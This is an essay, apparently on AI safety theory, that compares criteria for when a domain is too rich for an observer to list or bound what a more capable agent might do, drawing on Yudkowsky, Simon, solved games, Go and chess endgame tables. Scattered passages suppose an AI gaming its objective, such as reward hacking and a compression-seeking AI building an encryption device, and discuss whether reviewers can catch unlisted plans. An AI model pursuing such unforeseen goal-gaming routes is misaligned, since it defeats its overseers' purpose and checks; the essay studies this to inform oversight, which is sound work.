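# What makes a domain rich rather than narrow: the proposed criteria compared

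## What "rich" and "narrow" mean, and what a criterion has to predict

In the study of intelligent agents, a domain is the setting in which an agent acts. It consists of the situations that can occur (the state space), the actions available in each situation (the action space), and the results of each action. Tic-tac-toe and the stock market are both domains. Writers on AI safety call a domain narrow if an observer can survey everything a more capable agent might do in it, and rich if the observer cannot. Someone who builds a safeguard around a list of possible actions is assuming the domain is narrow enough for the list to be complete.

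Four features might each make a domain rich. The state and action space may be too large to search. Some of the rules may be unknown. The agent's actions may interact with causes that the observer's description leaves out, such as the electrical behaviour of the computer that runs a game. Or strategies may combine without limit, so that the result of one becomes a tool for the next. These features tend to occur together in everyday cases, so people rarely have to choose between them. Human psychology arguably has all four, and tic-tac-toe on paper, as usually understood, has none. The choice of criterion matters in mixed cases such as chess or formal logic. A criterion is useful in these cases only if it predicts that a stronger agent (one that searches more, knows more or plans better) will reach its goal in a way nobody had written down.

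### Yudkowsky's two conditions

Most of the vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He set it out on Arbital, a website planned as a successor to Wikipedia. On his definition a domain is rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that two things hold:

1. The search space is too large and irregular for our own intelligence to search it for all the best strategies. A strategy here is a rule that gives an action for each situation.
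2. The mechanics we know do not let us easily set absolute bounds. A bound is a proof, or a well-supported law, that no strategy can bring about a certain event or reach a certain goal.

The Arbital pages are short drafts, and some still carry reminders to fill them out. Arbital closed in 2017. LessWrong took over its text in February 2025, and the announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, invited readers to work on the stubs and incomplete pages. We therefore shouldn't rely too heavily on the exact wording, although one conjunction does matter. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?*, an explainer by a team of specialists and volunteers, gives the same two conditions but joins them with "or" where Yudkowsky has "and". Its example of a space too large to search is chess, so under that version chess is rich whether or not it meets the other condition.

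Yudkowsky, in *Logical game*, takes the opposite view of chess in its pure form. He writes that chess is rich when played in the real world but not when treated as a "logical" game, meaning a game that is the whole universe. In logical chess, only the board and the two players exist, and the rules of chess are the laws of physics, so nobody can bribe the opponent or rearrange the pieces while the opponent looks away.

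That follows only in part from his own definition. The rules of logical chess make some bounds obvious. For example, a player left with only a king cannot deliver checkmate, however clever the player. But nobody can tell just from reading the rules whether White can force a win from the opening position. Whether the known mechanics yield a bound depends on the outcome in question, so the second condition is a separate condition for each goal, which Yudkowsky does not discuss.

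The drafts also include a rival account, in Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, by which a problem is rich if more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. Logical chess is rich by this criterion too, since engines have kept improving for decades. A problem is not rich, however large its search space, if it has one good solution, every other option is equally bad, and nothing leads toward the good one. Guessing a long random password is an example, because a brilliant guesser does no better than a dull one.

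Yudkowsky also gave a one-line ordering, without argument, from narrowest to richest: logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the Internet, the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above logical Go, although Go has vastly more positions, so he was evidently not ranking by the size of the game. A real-world opponent has a mind and a body, and a player bent on winning can act on either. This idea underlies the claim in Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*.

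### What an observer can hold in mind

An agent is cognitively containable in a domain if the observer can hold all of its options in mind. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes a strong chess program playing a novice. The program is uncontainable on the board because the novice cannot imagine everything it might do, but it is easily containable in the room because the novice knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player is containable on the board, since a person who knows the basic strategies can also play perfectly and extra intelligence gives no advantage.

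The main reason to expect uncontainability in bigger games is an argument about Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could play at least as well as it did by making those moves yourself. You do not play that well, so you cannot make the predictions. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes this to the claim that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play.

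One reader objected that a patient person could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations on paper. This is possible in theory but completely impractical, and the principle covers only prediction without machine aid.

A more serious limit is that the argument concerns predicting which move an agent will pick, and an observer can list the possible moves without predicting that. In a position with twenty legal moves, anyone who knows the rules can write down all twenty, and Deep Blue is certain to play one of them, even though the observer has no idea which one or where the sequence leads. So the argument alone does not establish that a stronger agent will do something that isn't on the list. That depends on what kind of thing the list contains.

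A variant of the example shows that an observer can be nearly certain how a game will end while knowing almost nothing about which moves an agent will make. In Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves on every turn, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random from those same probabilities. Your predictions for any given turn are the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unexpected move from Deep Blue is bad news for you, because it probably found something you missed, while the same move from RandomBlue is good news.

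A program can also surprise humans without being better than them overall. Yudkowsky points out that a less competent program may search a part of the space that humans handle badly, and he thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit that description.

An agent is strongly uncontainable if the observer would not recognise its winning strategy as a winning one even when shown it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is cooling a house in the 11th century. People of the time could understand a proposal to run river water over nearby surfaces. But if they saw only a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation or demonstration, they would have no reason to expect it to cool anything, because they lacked the facts about pressure, temperature and electric power that make the design work. They could feel the cold air once the machine was running, but a safeguard needs to recognise a strategy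 from its description, before it is carried out.

The example is persuasive because we now know what people in the 11th century were missing. It cannot show whether present-day observers are missing anything comparable, or in which domains.

### Simon's six conditions

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and one of the founders of AI research, covered much of the same material four decades before Arbital, in his work on problem solving. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), he thought it impossible to formally define a well-structured problem and instead offered six conditions that a problem may meet to a greater or lesser extent. The right-hand column below compares them with the four candidate marks of richness.

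| Condition for a well-structured problem | What its failure corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1. A definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it | None of the four; it bears on recognising a solution |
| 2. A problem space with room for the start, the goal and every state reached or considered | Causes that the model leaves out |
| 3. A place in that space for every legal move, and for every move the solver might merely consider | Causes that the model leaves out |
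| 4. A place in one or more such spaces for any knowledge the solver can acquire | Strategies that combine without limit |
| 5. Where the problem involves acting on the outside world, complete accuracy about the laws of nature | Rules not fully known; causes that the model leaves out |
| 6. All of this with practicable amounts of computation and search | Size of the state and action space |

The fit is inexact in places. Condition 5 combines two things that should be separated, as Simon's own discussion of a robot shows. The robot's internal picture of its surroundings is inexact because it omits most of the detail of the room and because the robot predicts the effects of actions without exact knowledge of the laws that govern them. A robot could know the physics of friction perfectly and have no entry for the puddle on the floor, or it could represent the puddle and be wrong about friction.

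Condition 4 bars the solver from using resources that "occur" to it midway. Simon's example is proving a theorem in formal logic. A logician who is stuck may reason about the system in a metalanguage, use a truth table as a model, or borrow the plan of a similar proof. If the solver has to declare every such resource at the outset, a problem solved with a new one is ill structured. Simon remarks that ingenuity generally requires violating this condition. Architects violate it routinely, and he thought it hopeless to define a problem space for house design that would cover every new alternative. Planners have a related idea in their "wicked problems". A single unforeseen trick is enough to break condition 4. Open-ended composition is a much stronger property, because it requires that results keep becoming new tools with no last stage.

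Simon concluded that problems in the world are ill structured and become well structured only as somebody formalises them for a solver. He wrote that it was not much of an exaggeration to say that no well-structured problems exist. He described chess as well structured "in the small", when a player chooses a single move, but ill structured "in the large", over a whole game, because each reply by the opponent changes the problem.

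At full strength, this claim would make the label fit every domain, so the label would not help predict anything about any of them. The claim is still useful because it implies that a domain is narrow when someone has chosen what to leave out. Logical tic-tac-toe is narrow because someone decided to consider only the board. A list that is complete for the formal version of a problem can therefore be badly incomplete for the real one. Simon himself was optimistic. He wanted to show that machines would need no new kind of process to handle ill-structured problems, and he was not worrying about what they might find there.

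### A property of the domain, or a relation?

People still use Simon's distinction, though not always as he did. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) sorts tasks for language models on a scale that David Jonassen proposed in 2000. The scale runs from well-structured problems, with clear goals, known solution paths and predictable outcomes, to ill-structured ones that lack them. The paper classes theorem proving as well-structured, but Simon had denied that it is well-structured for every solver. The disagreement is over what counts as a known solution path. The rules of inference are the same for everyone, but only someone who has found a path to the proof knows it.

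Simon wrote that his conditions generally express a relation between a problem domain and the power of the mechanism trying to solve it, and that "practicable" computation means practicable given the solver's computing power and patience. Yudkowsky's definition is also relative, as the words "relative to our own intelligence" show, but to an observer watching something else work on the problem. Richness in his sense therefore involves the agent as a third party, in addition to the domain and the observer.

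Research on open-endedness has taken the same approach. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines a system as open-ended to an observer if the things it produces are novel and learnable. They are learnable if seeing a longer history of them makes the next one more predictable. Flicking through television channels gives novelty without learnability, because the channels already seen don't help predict the next one. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats the central property as producing, over an infinite horizon, elements that an observer considers novel.

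A criterion that mentions only the domain, such as the number of possible states, therefore cannot by itself separate rich domains from narrow ones. But it might still be useful in the way a box's weight is. Whether a box is too heavy to lift depends on who is lifting it, yet its weight is still the most useful thing to know about it. Similarly, the number of states might be the right quantity to measure, with a cut-off that depends on the observer.

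Observers may also rank domains differently, which is a harder problem than differing on the cut-off. A computer with an endgame tablebase (a stored record of perfect play) can survey every chess ending with a handful of pieces but can't predict how a certain person will take a joke. That person's oldest friend may be able to predict the reaction but not survey the endings. A single score for each domain couldn't match both rankings.

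Whether an observer can predict a move depends partly on the observer's tools, which are not part of the domain. In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and instead moved its bishop to e4, which surprised many who were watching. ChessBase's *Deep Blue's cheating move* reports that years later the engine Komodo 8, given the position one move earlier, took a little over two minutes to produce a main line that included the bishop move. An observer with Komodo 8 could have predicted the move, though the rules of chess and the number of positions had not changed.

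### Fixing the test

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* gives a semi-formal scheme to build on. A programmer gives an AI a goal *U*, considers a set *N* of options, and finds that π₁ scores highest on *U*. The AI searches a different set *M*, which contains π₁ but also an option π₀ that the programmer never considered and that has a higher expected score (E[*U* | π₀] > E[*U* | π₁]). This is a problem when π₀ does badly by *V*, the programmer's own standard of what is good.

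The worked example comes from a 2009 conference, where the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should seek to compress its sensory data better and better. He expected this to lead it to science and art. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI would do better to build a device that encrypts regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. This plan was missing from the proposal, though it takes only a sentence to explain. No agent has carried it out, so it is evidence about the person who makes the list, not about any machine.

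To turn the scheme into a test, take a route to be a way of reaching a goal, described at a stated level of detail. Write *d*(*r*) for the description of route *r* at level *d*, and *L* for the observer's list at that level. Then *r* is an unlisted route if it works and *d*(*r*) is not in *L*. Four things have to be settled before the verdict means anything:

- **Who writes the list.** A named person or team, with stated tools and a stated amount of time. Each entry is something the writer believes could work, and it has to rule something out. "It will win somehow" is not an entry, and neither is "some sequence of legal moves".
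- **At what level of detail.** The writer fixes this in advance, so that nobody can blur or sharpen an entry afterwards to fit the result.
- **Before which agent acts.** A list that was good enough for Deep Blue may fail against a later program. The writer may use what weaker agents have done, but closes the list before seeing anything from the agent under test.
- **What counts as a miss.** The agent takes, or somebody demonstrates, a route that reaches the goal and fits no entry. Failed attempts do not count. The goal is the one by which the agent is scored, so reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, does count.

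The level of detail can reverse the verdict. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, quote the grandmaster Matthew Sadler on how its pieces "swarm around the opponent's king". Anyone who had read that could write down "it will attack the king" before a game began.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, later gave grandmasters positions to solve and compared their answers with AlphaZero's. In one position, White was a pawn down. The grandmaster pushed a pawn to g4, as AlphaZero did, and saw that White should play on the kingside, where Black's king stood. But the grandmaster missed the continuation, in which the queen moves to g2 and the g- and h-pawns advance slowly. "It didn't occur to me," the player wrote of the queen move. AlphaZero's plan is on the list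 if the entry is "attack the king", but not if the entry is the grandmaster's exact sequence of moves, even though the position, the observer and the agent are the same in both cases.

A route that is missing from a coarse list is also missing from any detailed list that the coarse one summarizes. The reverse does not hold, because a coarse entry can cover routes that the detailed list leaves out. For example, nearly every long game against a strong program is missing from a list of complete move sequences, but every such game is covered by the entry "it will try to win." For a safeguard, a natural level of detail is one that counts two routes as the same if the same precaution would block both.

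Coarse entries can fail too. In another of Schut and colleagues' positions, most players would continue on the kingside by capturing on h5 with the rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that kept White's advantage. An observer who had written only "attack the king" would have missed the plan as well as the move.

Someone may also consider a route and reject it. In a later puzzle, a grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move, a pawn push to a4, but rejected it because of a rook move in reply. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as misplaced and pushed the pawn further. That route is unlisted under the rules above because the writer did not believe in it, even though the grandmaster had thought of the move and misjudged it.

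### Bounds and recognition

Being able to list the routes is different from being able to bound the outcomes. In tic-tac-toe, the player who moves first can always force at least a draw, so no opponent, however able, can beat a first player who knows the game. This bound covers even routes that nobody has thought of, which no list can do. Unlike a bound, a forecast such as "Deep Blue will probably win" excludes no outcome, even when it is well founded.

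An observer who fails to list a route might still recognise it. Schut and colleagues tested something close to this with four grandmasters. Each player tried a set of puzzles unaided, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's analysis, and then tried new puzzles built on the same ideas. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. The samples are small, with 12 to 16 puzzles at each stage, and the last gain amounts to a single puzzle. An answer also counted as correct only if it agreed with AlphaZero's, and the new puzzles may have been easier or harder than the old ones.

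The players' comments are better evidence of recognition than the scores are. The grandmaster who had missed the queen move called it "nice" and could explain that the plan worked because Black had no active moves and White was in no hurry. The route was therefore recognisable even though it was unlisted. An 11th-century observer would neither have listed the air conditioner nor recognised it, and that observer's idea of what was physically possible would also have been a poor source of bounds.

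The precautions left to an observer depend on which of these failures they face. If they have a sound bound on the harmful outcome, they don't need a complete list of routes to it. If some routes are unlisted but recognisable, a reviewer who sees each plan before the agent acts can still stop the bad ones. Review doesn't help if the reviewer can't recognise what a plan would do. For example, an 11th-century reviewer could study the blueprint of an air conditioner indefinitely and still not know that it would cool the house.

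## Size of the state and action space

The simplest proposal is that a domain is rich when it is too big to search. Size can mean the number of states, such as positions in a board game. It can also mean the number of possible games, where a game is a complete sequence of moves and one position may occur in many games. Finally, it can mean the number of deterministic strategies, each of which fixes one action for every state. With |S| states and at most |A| actions in each, there are at most |A|^|S| such strategies.

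These counts can differ enormously for the same game. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 positions and 255,168 possible games, but the player who moves first has 9 × 7⁷² × 5⁷⁵⁶ × 3¹³⁷² deterministic strategies, or about 10¹²⁴⁵. That player has nine choices on the empty board, seven in each of the 72 positions with two marks, five in each of the 756 with four marks, and three in each of the 1,372 unfinished positions with six. Most of the number of strategies comes from instructions for positions that the strategy's own earlier moves prevent. Tic-tac-toe would be rich if we measured richness by strategies, so the comparisons below use positions and games.

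### Solved games

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes three senses of "solved". A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result of perfect play from the starting position but not how to achieve it. It is weakly solved if we also have a strategy that achieves that result with reasonable computing power. It is strongly solved if we know the result of perfect play from every position that can arise.

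| Game | Positions | Possible games | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | 255,168 | Strongly solved: draw |
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10¹² | 10²¹ | Strongly solved: first player wins |
| Checkers | 10²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | Weakly solved in 2007: draw |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | 10⁵⁸ | Weakly solved in 2023: draw |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | 10¹²⁰ | Unsolved, except endings with up to seven pieces |
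| Go (19 × 19) | 10¹⁷⁰ | 10⁵⁰⁵ | Unsolved, except on very small boards |

The figures for the larger games are rough. Takizawa's estimate for Othello, for instance, assumes about ten available moves at each of 58 turns.

The solved games are the smaller ones, which is some evidence that size matters. But solving a game can take far less work than its number of positions suggests. Takizawa proved that Othello is a draw by searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, or roughly one in seven billion of the game's total. To prove that a player can avoid losing, you need only one good move for that player in each position you reach, together with every possible reply. Takizawa chose 2,587 early positions whose values would together establish the draw, and a modified Othello program then checked them using 1.5 billion later positions.

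Much of the computing went into positions that already looked clearly won or lost, and Takizawa concluded that a proof cannot skip them.

A weak solution guarantees a player a minimum result without anyone examining every position in the game. No opponent can beat a player who follows the Othello proof, but someone playing from their own judgment has no such guarantee. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) points out that a player in a theoretically drawn position may be one small mistake away from losing.

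Some bounds on the outcome of a game can be proved without search, even when the game is roughly as large as chess. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed a version of chess in which players may pass. White can then be sure of at least a draw, whatever Black does. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position with the colours swapped, so Black has no winning move either.

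Compression can also help, as it did in Connect Four. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) built a look-up table previously believed infeasible by handling whole sets of positions at once. The saving is limited because, with a natural encoding, the size of such a table grows exponentially with the number of rows or columns.

### Small boards of Go

Go is the best domain for comparing size with the effort needed to solve it, because the board can be almost any shape. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) solved boards with up to 30 intersections, compared with 361 on a full board. On boards with at least two rows, the work grew about tenfold for every two or three intersections added. The number of ways to fill the board grows at about the same rate, since each intersection can be black, white or empty, so size predicts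 effort quite well for these boards. They had not solved the 6 × 6 board, which they estimated by extrapolation would take 50 days or more on one of their machines.

Boards with a single row do not fit the pattern. Proving Black's best result took 1.5 billion search steps on a 1 × 12 board and 1.9 billion on a 2 × 12 board, although the larger board has about half a million times as many arrangements of stones. On the 1 × 12 board, the search visited about 163,000 different nodes, each about 9,400 times on average.

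In Go, the positional superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The legal moves on identical boards can therefore differ, depending on how each game went. The full state is the board plus the set of earlier boards, so a count of board positions omits part of the state. The rule can also change the result. On a 4 × 7 board, Black wins all 28 points under an older treatment of repetition but wins by only 12 under superko.

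The 1 × 12 board also has a winning sequence that a sensible list of moves would leave out. An eye is an empty point surrounded by a group of stones, and players learn not to fill their own eyes without good reason. Kharma and Schintke let their program skip most such moves for the side whose win it was trying to prove. With this shortcut, the program could not prove Black's best result. When they let it consider every move, it found a win in which Black's 31st move fills one of Black's own eyes and White immediately captures three stones. The sacrifice works because it changes which boards can recur later.

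Kharma and Schintke knew that searching only a list of moves worth considering might miss wins, and they kept the full search as a fallback. The list was reasonable but still failed on a board with at most 531,441 arrangements, which shows that such a list can leave out a good route even in a small domain.

### Nim, a large game with a short answer

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of stones from any one heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The mathematician Charles Bouton published the winning strategy in 1901.

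In Nim, the player to move can force a win exactly when the heap sizes, written in binary and added without carrying, have a nonzero total. Adding without carrying means that a column gives 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary, so their total is 010, or 2, and the player to move can win. The winning moves are those that make the total zero. The only one here is to cut the heap of 3 to 1, because making the total zero by changing either of the other heaps would require adding to it.

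A move changes exactly one heap, so it turns a zero total into a non-zero one. If the total is not zero, some heap has a 1 in the leftmost column where the total has a 1, and the player can shrink that heap to the size that makes the total zero. A player who keeps leaving a total of zero will therefore take the last stone.

Nim with 100 heaps of up to a million stones each has about 10⁶⁰⁰ positions, far more than Go. Yet a patient person can find a winning move, if one exists, with pencil and paper, because every winning move follows the same rule of making the nim-sum (the bitwise XOR of the heap sizes) zero. Size alone is therefore not enough to make a domain rich.

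Nim also shows how much depends on what the observer knows. In 1900, a player facing a hundred large heaps without knowing the winning rule would have lost to an opponent who knew it, through a strategy the player had not considered. A year later, the player could have learned the strategy from Bouton's paper. The number of positions had not changed, so it can't account for the difference. Unlike an air conditioner in the 11th century, the strategy was also easy to recognise once explained, because the explanation needs only arithmetic.

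Nim is an impartial game, which *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025) defines as a game in which both players always have the same moves available. A theorem from 1935 assigns a number to every position in such a game, and the number is zero exactly when the player to move is in a losing position. But the theorem doesn't provide a quick way to calculate that number for every game, so researchers still use heavy computer search on impartial games.

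### Irregularity as length of description

Yudkowsky's definition required a search space to be "too large and irregular". A domain could be called irregular to the extent that its best strategies have no short description. By this measure, Nim is fairly regular, because its best strategy can be described in a couple of sentences, even though a table of moves would need a line for every position.

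This definition needs a limit on running time, because without one every finite game with short rules would count as regular. Perfect chess, for example, has a short description: follow every line of play to the end, then work backwards to choose the best move. Shannon described this procedure in 1950, and a programmer could write it in a few pages, but no computer could finish running it. The definition should therefore use the length of the shortest description the observer could carry out in the time available.

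In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) measured something close to this. A language model wrote every weight of a set of small neural networks, without training them. Each network chose its move in a single pass, with no search. Where a network's general rules gave the wrong move, the model could store the right move for that position as an exception. The table below gives the number of exceptions per thousand positions.

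| Game | Stored exceptions per thousand positions |
|---|---|
| Nim, three heaps | 0 |
| Connect Four, reduced board | 7.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 17.7 |
| Othello, reduced board | 47.3 |
| Dots and Boxes | 135.8 |
| Wythoff's game | 890 |
| Two chess endgames | 1,000 |

The Nim network has 4,323 weights. Its size depends on the number of possible moves, which is 24, and not on the number of positions.

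Wythoff's game resembles Nim, but it has two heaps, and a player may also take equal numbers from both. A one-line formula gives its losing positions. For each whole number *n*, the heap sizes are *n* times the golden ratio (about 1.618) and *n* times its square, both rounded down, which gives 1 and 2, 3 and 5, 4 and 7, and so on. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. This formula is short in mathematical notation, but the golden ratio is irrational, and no network of this type with a fixed size can compute the formula exactly for every *n*, so the model had to store a table.

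The chess results show the same dependence. With best play, beating a lone king takes at most sixteen moves with king and rook and ten with king and queen. Beginners learn to win both endgames from a page of instructions because they can look a few moves ahead, which the networks could not do. The networks succeeded 84.9 and 100 percent of the time when the task was a one-move tactic, but only 0.57 and 9.13 percent of the time in full games. Garrido Merchán concluded that the number of stored exceptions did not predict which networks would fail, but the number of moves spanned by the deciding tactic did. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from eight games, and the only two failures were the chess endgames.

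Description length is also hard to know in advance. Garrido Merchán stresses that any known strategy sets only an upper limit on the length, because a shorter one may exist. No general algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program that produces a given result.

Looking for patterns in known results can mislead. In Kharma and Schintke's results for single-row Go boards, Black's winning margin on boards of length 9 to 15 runs 0, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1, 2. At length 16 the margin is 1, although repeating the pattern would give 2. Someone who had stopped at 15 would have believed in a short rule that is false. A Nim player in 1900 could have made the opposite mistake of believing that the game had no short rule.

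### Chess endgame tables

A chess endgame table covers every position with a given set of pieces, and a program builds it by working backwards from the checkmates. According to the Lichess announcement *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, generating the seven-piece tables took five months on two machines, one of which ran 384 threads. A comment on Lichess gives the number of positions as 423,836,835,667,331.

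The compressed tables take up about 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position, so seven-piece chess has a good deal of regularity that a computer can use. But this method only gives an upper limit on the length of the description, and nobody could learn a description 18.4 terabytes long.

One of the seven-piece positions is a forced checkmate in 549 moves, ignoring the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. At any point, a person can look up the best move in the table and confirm that it wins, but the table contains no plan above the level of single moves and no explanation of why one quiet king move is better than another. By Yudkowsky's test, the player with the table is uncontainable for someone reasoning unaided, even though a machine has enumerated everything that player could do.

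Engines without the tables can also struggle. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes an ending in which an engine finds the right move but rates Black as only slightly better, then shuffles its pieces for about a hundred moves. A person analysing the position with that engine might well conclude that there was no win, although the table proves that there is one.

Enumeration stops soon after this point, far short of the 32 pieces that start a game of chess. Lichess' *Op1* announced 63 tebibytes of tables covering a large subset of practical eight-piece positions. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, posted on a programmers' forum, Koistinen (2026) estimated that a full eight-piece set would take about three years with 150 large hard disks, just for White's wins. Another programmer replied that the assumed speed was much too optimistic, but thought Koistinen had overcounted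 the tables.

### Scoring domains in general

Most domains, unlike board games, have no natural units to count. In *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023) tried to devise scores that would apply to any domain. Their work was part of a US defence research programme on AI systems that encounter new situations. The practical motive was failures such as that of an underwater robot whose planner worked in simulation. At sea, the robot could get stuck replanning because its noisy sensors gave many different readings for effectively the same situation.

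They separate intrinsic complexity, which is independent of the agent, from extrinsic complexity, which depends on the agent's goals, plans and skills. An earlier paper, Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, had proposed the same split. The later one adds three kinds of measure:

- Dimensionality is the size of the space, usually as the base-10 logarithm of the number of states or games.
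- Sparsity concerns how rare success is, for example the share of possible action sequences that reach the goal.
- Diversity concerns how hard the domain is to summarise. They estimate it mainly with entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread.

The dimensionality scores give some odd rankings. In one case study, the task is to make a pogo stick in a modified version of the video game Minecraft. Doctor and colleagues count about 10⁶⁰ states and 10⁸¹⁶ possible games for this task, which is more states than chess and more possible games than Go. They also explain how such numbers can be misleading. An agent told to chop down one tree, in a forest with a million trees and a thousand useful objects, faces an astronomical number of states, but it can walk to the nearest tree and cut it down.

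In continuous domains, the number of states also depends on how finely each variable is divided. In CartPole, one of the test domains, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The paper allows 100 values each for the cart's position and the pole's angle and 10 for each of their velocities, which makes a million states. A finer division would give more states for the same task, and the paper calls the choice of precision "somewhat arbitrary".

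The CartPole results are also the paper's most direct test of whether the scores track difficulty. Raising gravity from 9.8 to 250 metres per second squared roughly halved a learning agent's average performance. The number of states did not change, the estimated share of successful action sequences fell only from 0.117 to 0.112, and the entropy of the observations fell from 20.6 to 17.6. An agent-dependent measure tracked difficulty better. The number of network layers an agent needed to balance the pole rose when gravity was higher in the test than in training. But this measure requires training agents and observing their performance, so it can't be applied to an agent stronger than any yet built.

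The paper interprets the diversity score inconsistently. It says that diversity is greatest when normalised entropy is near 0.5, so it treats a value of 0.925 for a set of photographs as a sign of low diversity. But it treats values near 1 for the board game Monopoly as a sign of high complexity.

As evidence that complexity scores have predictive value, Doctor and colleagues cite a 2014 study of text classification in which a standard classifier performed worse on more complex bodies of text. They leave open whether tasks in more complex domains are necessarily harder or only harder on average. Their experiments measure how well agents perform, not whether an agent succeeds in a way that nobody had listed.

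### What size rules out

The best argument for size is that it can make exhaustive checking impossible. Takizawa's program searched about 12 million positions per second per gigahertz on each processor core. At that rate, a million cores running at three gigahertz would need about 4 × 10²³ years to visit every chess position once. In a domain that large, a complete list of routes or a bound on the outcome requires an argument that covers many positions at once. We have such arguments for Nim and for chess with passing, but not for whether White can force a win in ordinary chess.

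Large games have also produced the best-known surprises, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A large space leaves room for good moves that people have never examined, but it need not contain any, as in the random password example.

A small state and action space gives a firmer guarantee because a computer can check every case, although the eye-filling win in Go shows that people may still overlook one. The guarantee covers only the formal game. For example, a table of all 5,478 tic-tac-toe positions doesn't cover what happens if a player erases the opponent's mark.

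## Whether the rules are fully known

Under another proposal, a domain of any size is narrow if the observer knows what every action does, and rich if some of the rules are hidden. This classifies the easy cases correctly, since a child can learn all the rules of tic-tac-toe, while nobody has written down all the rules of human behaviour.

The reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

1. The observer knows every rule of the domain, meaning which actions each situation allows and what each action leads to.
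2. Everything an agent can bring about in the domain follows from the rules and the starting situation.
3. Anyone who knows a set of facts also knows whatever follows from them.
4. So the observer knows everything an agent can bring about, and no option can come as a surprise.

Premise 2 is true by definition in a formal game, but premise 3 is false because nobody has the ability it describes, which philosophers call logical omniscience. A logically omniscient person would know every theorem that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and would solve a sudoku as soon as they read the printed digits, because those digits and the rules determine the answer.

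If we weaken premise 3 to cover only what a person could work out eventually, the conclusion is only that the observer could eventually foresee every option, which may take longer than anyone has. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, counts logical omniscience among the problems that look different once we ask how many steps a computation takes. Simon thought that problems like chess seem well defined only because people confuse a solver of unlimited power with the limited one that has to play. He did not mean formal undecidability. A known procedure may be certain to reach the answer but take too long to be useful.

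### Move 37

Go is a good test of this criterion because its rules fit on a page, yet strong players have spent many centuries working out their consequences. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints David Silver's account of the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol in Seoul, which Silver attended with the DeepMind team. AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. Some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

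Silver said that the move broke "every rule that Go players are taught". Those rules are advice on playing well, whereas the rules of the game allow a stone on almost any empty point. The move was therefore legal, even though people didn't consider it a good one.

A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself. Silver says that over 40 days of training, it discovered the joseki that people use, which are standard sequences for the corners of the board, then dropped some of them in favour of sequences that people had not known. Top players now study and play the new ones.

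Silver is hardly a neutral judge of AlphaGo's creativity, and his remark that the program found all of the human joseki is a recollection from an interview. Even so, the rediscovery suggests that the human collection was good, since a program that started from only the rules arrived at the same moves. Yet generations of players who knew every rule had missed other sequences that players now prefer. Players adopted these after seeing them, though they may have done so partly because they trusted a program that kept winning.

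### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

AlphaGo was a better player than the people it surprised. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that programs that play Go badly can also find unexpected ways to win. They trained an adversary, a program whose only task was to beat one fixed version of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network about any position but could not see its weights. In a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

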